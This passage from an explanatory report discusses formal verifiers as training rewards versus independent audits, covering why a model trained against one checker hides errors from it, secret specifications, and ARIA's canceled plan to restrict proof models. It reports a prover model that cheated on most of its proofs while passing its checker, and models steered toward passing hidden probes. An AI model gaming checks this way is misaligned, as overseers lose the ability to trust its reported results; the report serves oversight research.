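| Logic problems (*SAT-RL*) | Competition mathematics | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| Formal mathematics (Goedel-Prover-V2) | General tool use | 89.4% | Nearly 0% |
| 100 examples of searching Lean's library (same prover) | General tool use | Nearly 0% | 83.8% |

The last row suggests that a narrow prover's inability to act as a general agent may not make it safe to release. Chung and colleagues restored most of the lost skill with 100 examples, all about Lean, so the earlier training had suppressed the skill without erasing it.

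These studies suggest that formal training improves skills outside logic and verification, but only modestly. The models were small, though, and some of the evidence comes from puzzles. None of the studies trained a large model on formal proofs with a verifier's reward alone and then measured its ordinary coding ability. Companies also already reward models for passing unit tests, so the concern is only how much capability a verifier would add beyond that.

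### Why training and audits need different checks

Even if better verifiers add little capability, using the same verifier for training and approval makes its approval less reliable. Training reinforces any submission the verifier accepts, including those it accepts by mistake. After training, the model's remaining errors are mostly ones the verifier misses.

Suppose a trained model has produced 1,000 programs that its training checker accepts, and 20 of them are faulty. Running the same checker again finds none of the 20, because it accepted them all the first time. A different checker that misses a quarter of the faulty programs finds the other 15. The second checker doesn't have to be better overall, as long as it has different weaknesses. Meituan's old check passed nearly all of its model's proofs, and only a new one revealed that the model had cheated on most of them.

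A second verifier has to differ from the first in the part that is flawed. A second Lean kernel helps against bugs in the first, but not against a weak specification. An auditor can catch a program like the `Find` that always reports "not found" by checking it against a specification that includes the missing clause.

An audit stays independent only if its results never influence training, even when the audit is hidden from the model. The model never saw Ma and colleagues' probes, but training still steered it toward passing them because passing raised its score. The same was true of the hidden tests in the patch experiment.

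Developers can break this rule without noticing. Suppose an audit wrongly passes a flawed model 10% of the time. If a company keeps training new versions until one passes, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 flawed versions passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The company has selected for the audit's mistakes even though it never used the audit as a reward. To prevent this, auditors can limit the number of attempts and write new specifications after each failure.

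Feedback can interfere with an audit even when nobody is training a model. *When Correctness Feedback Erases Evidence* (2026) studied audits meant to expose incomplete specifications in Verus and found that removing the compiler, verifier and test messages improved results by 22.2 points. The feedback probably pushed the model toward the behavior the programmer intended, when the audit needed examples of unintended behavior that the specification allowed. The same benefit did not appear in Dafny or Lean. In Dafny, the strongest models already did nearly as well as possible, so they had little to gain. The result supports separating auditing from correctness feedback in Verus, but it doesn't yet establish a general rule.

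### Options and how to enforce them

Lean, Dafny and Verus are open source, so nobody can stop a developer from using them as a training reward. This limits every plan to reserve verification for oversight.

Any public checker can become a training reward, so audits should use a secret specification. An auditor can write requirements that follow from the original request and keep them from the team that trains the model. To show that nobody changed them later, the auditor can publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file, before training begins and reveal the file afterwards. More simply, a customer can write the specification after training has ended.

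A verifier may reject a program that meets a hidden specification because the program's annotations are too weak to prove it. The auditor then needs a second model to complete the proof, or has to test the program against the specification on concrete inputs. The auditor also must not demand behavior that no programmer could have inferred from the request.

Inside a company, this arrangement depends on access controls and records of who has used the audit. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the training team has seen the audit, so an external auditor is more convincing. Formally verified kernels need less secrecy than other checkers. If the proof of soundness is right, a model trained against such a kernel can't find a false statement that the kernel will accept as proved, although it can still exploit the specification or the surrounding software.

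ARIA made a serious attempt to restrict proof models in its April 2025 call. It offered £18 million to a single nonprofit to develop the program's AI models, which it warned could carry substantial risks of misuse. The nonprofit would have had to review every decision to publish research, sell licenses, give outsiders access or release weights, and to maintain security strong enough to prevent the models from spreading by accident.

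ARIA canceled the plan before choosing anyone. Dalrymple explained that the necessary abilities would probably soon arrive "by default" in general models. The decision is therefore evidence that one organization could no longer control the risk of misuse by restricting its own models, but not that the risk was small. Ammann's program now pays teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team attacks each result. This work depends on capable models, but ARIA doesn't have to train them.

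Restriction looks even harder now. Meituan released the weights of its 560-billion-parameter Lean prover, and nobody can take back the copies. *Numina-Lean-Agent* succeeded with an ordinary coding agent, so an effective restriction would have to cover general models too. Restriction would also keep proofs from the volunteers who maintain widely used software and could benefit most from cheaper verification.

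**Open checkers with closed environments.** A company could leave the checkers public but keep its training tasks, scoring programs and hidden tests private. This requires no new law, and a funder can make secrecy a condition of a grant. But others can build substitutes. Ma and colleagues made more than 1,500 tasks by automatically removing parts of the programs in DafnyBench, and Wilf and colleagues had a model invent new tasks. *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* reports that its author collected 54,000 tests from public code, which collaborators are turning into Lean problems.

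Keeping an environment private would therefore slow a small group more than a large company. It would also hurt safety, because outsiders couldn't inspect it for weak specifications or missing checks. A reasonable compromise is to publish the checker and the scoring code, where outside inspection is most useful, and withhold a set of audit specifications that the company never uses in training.
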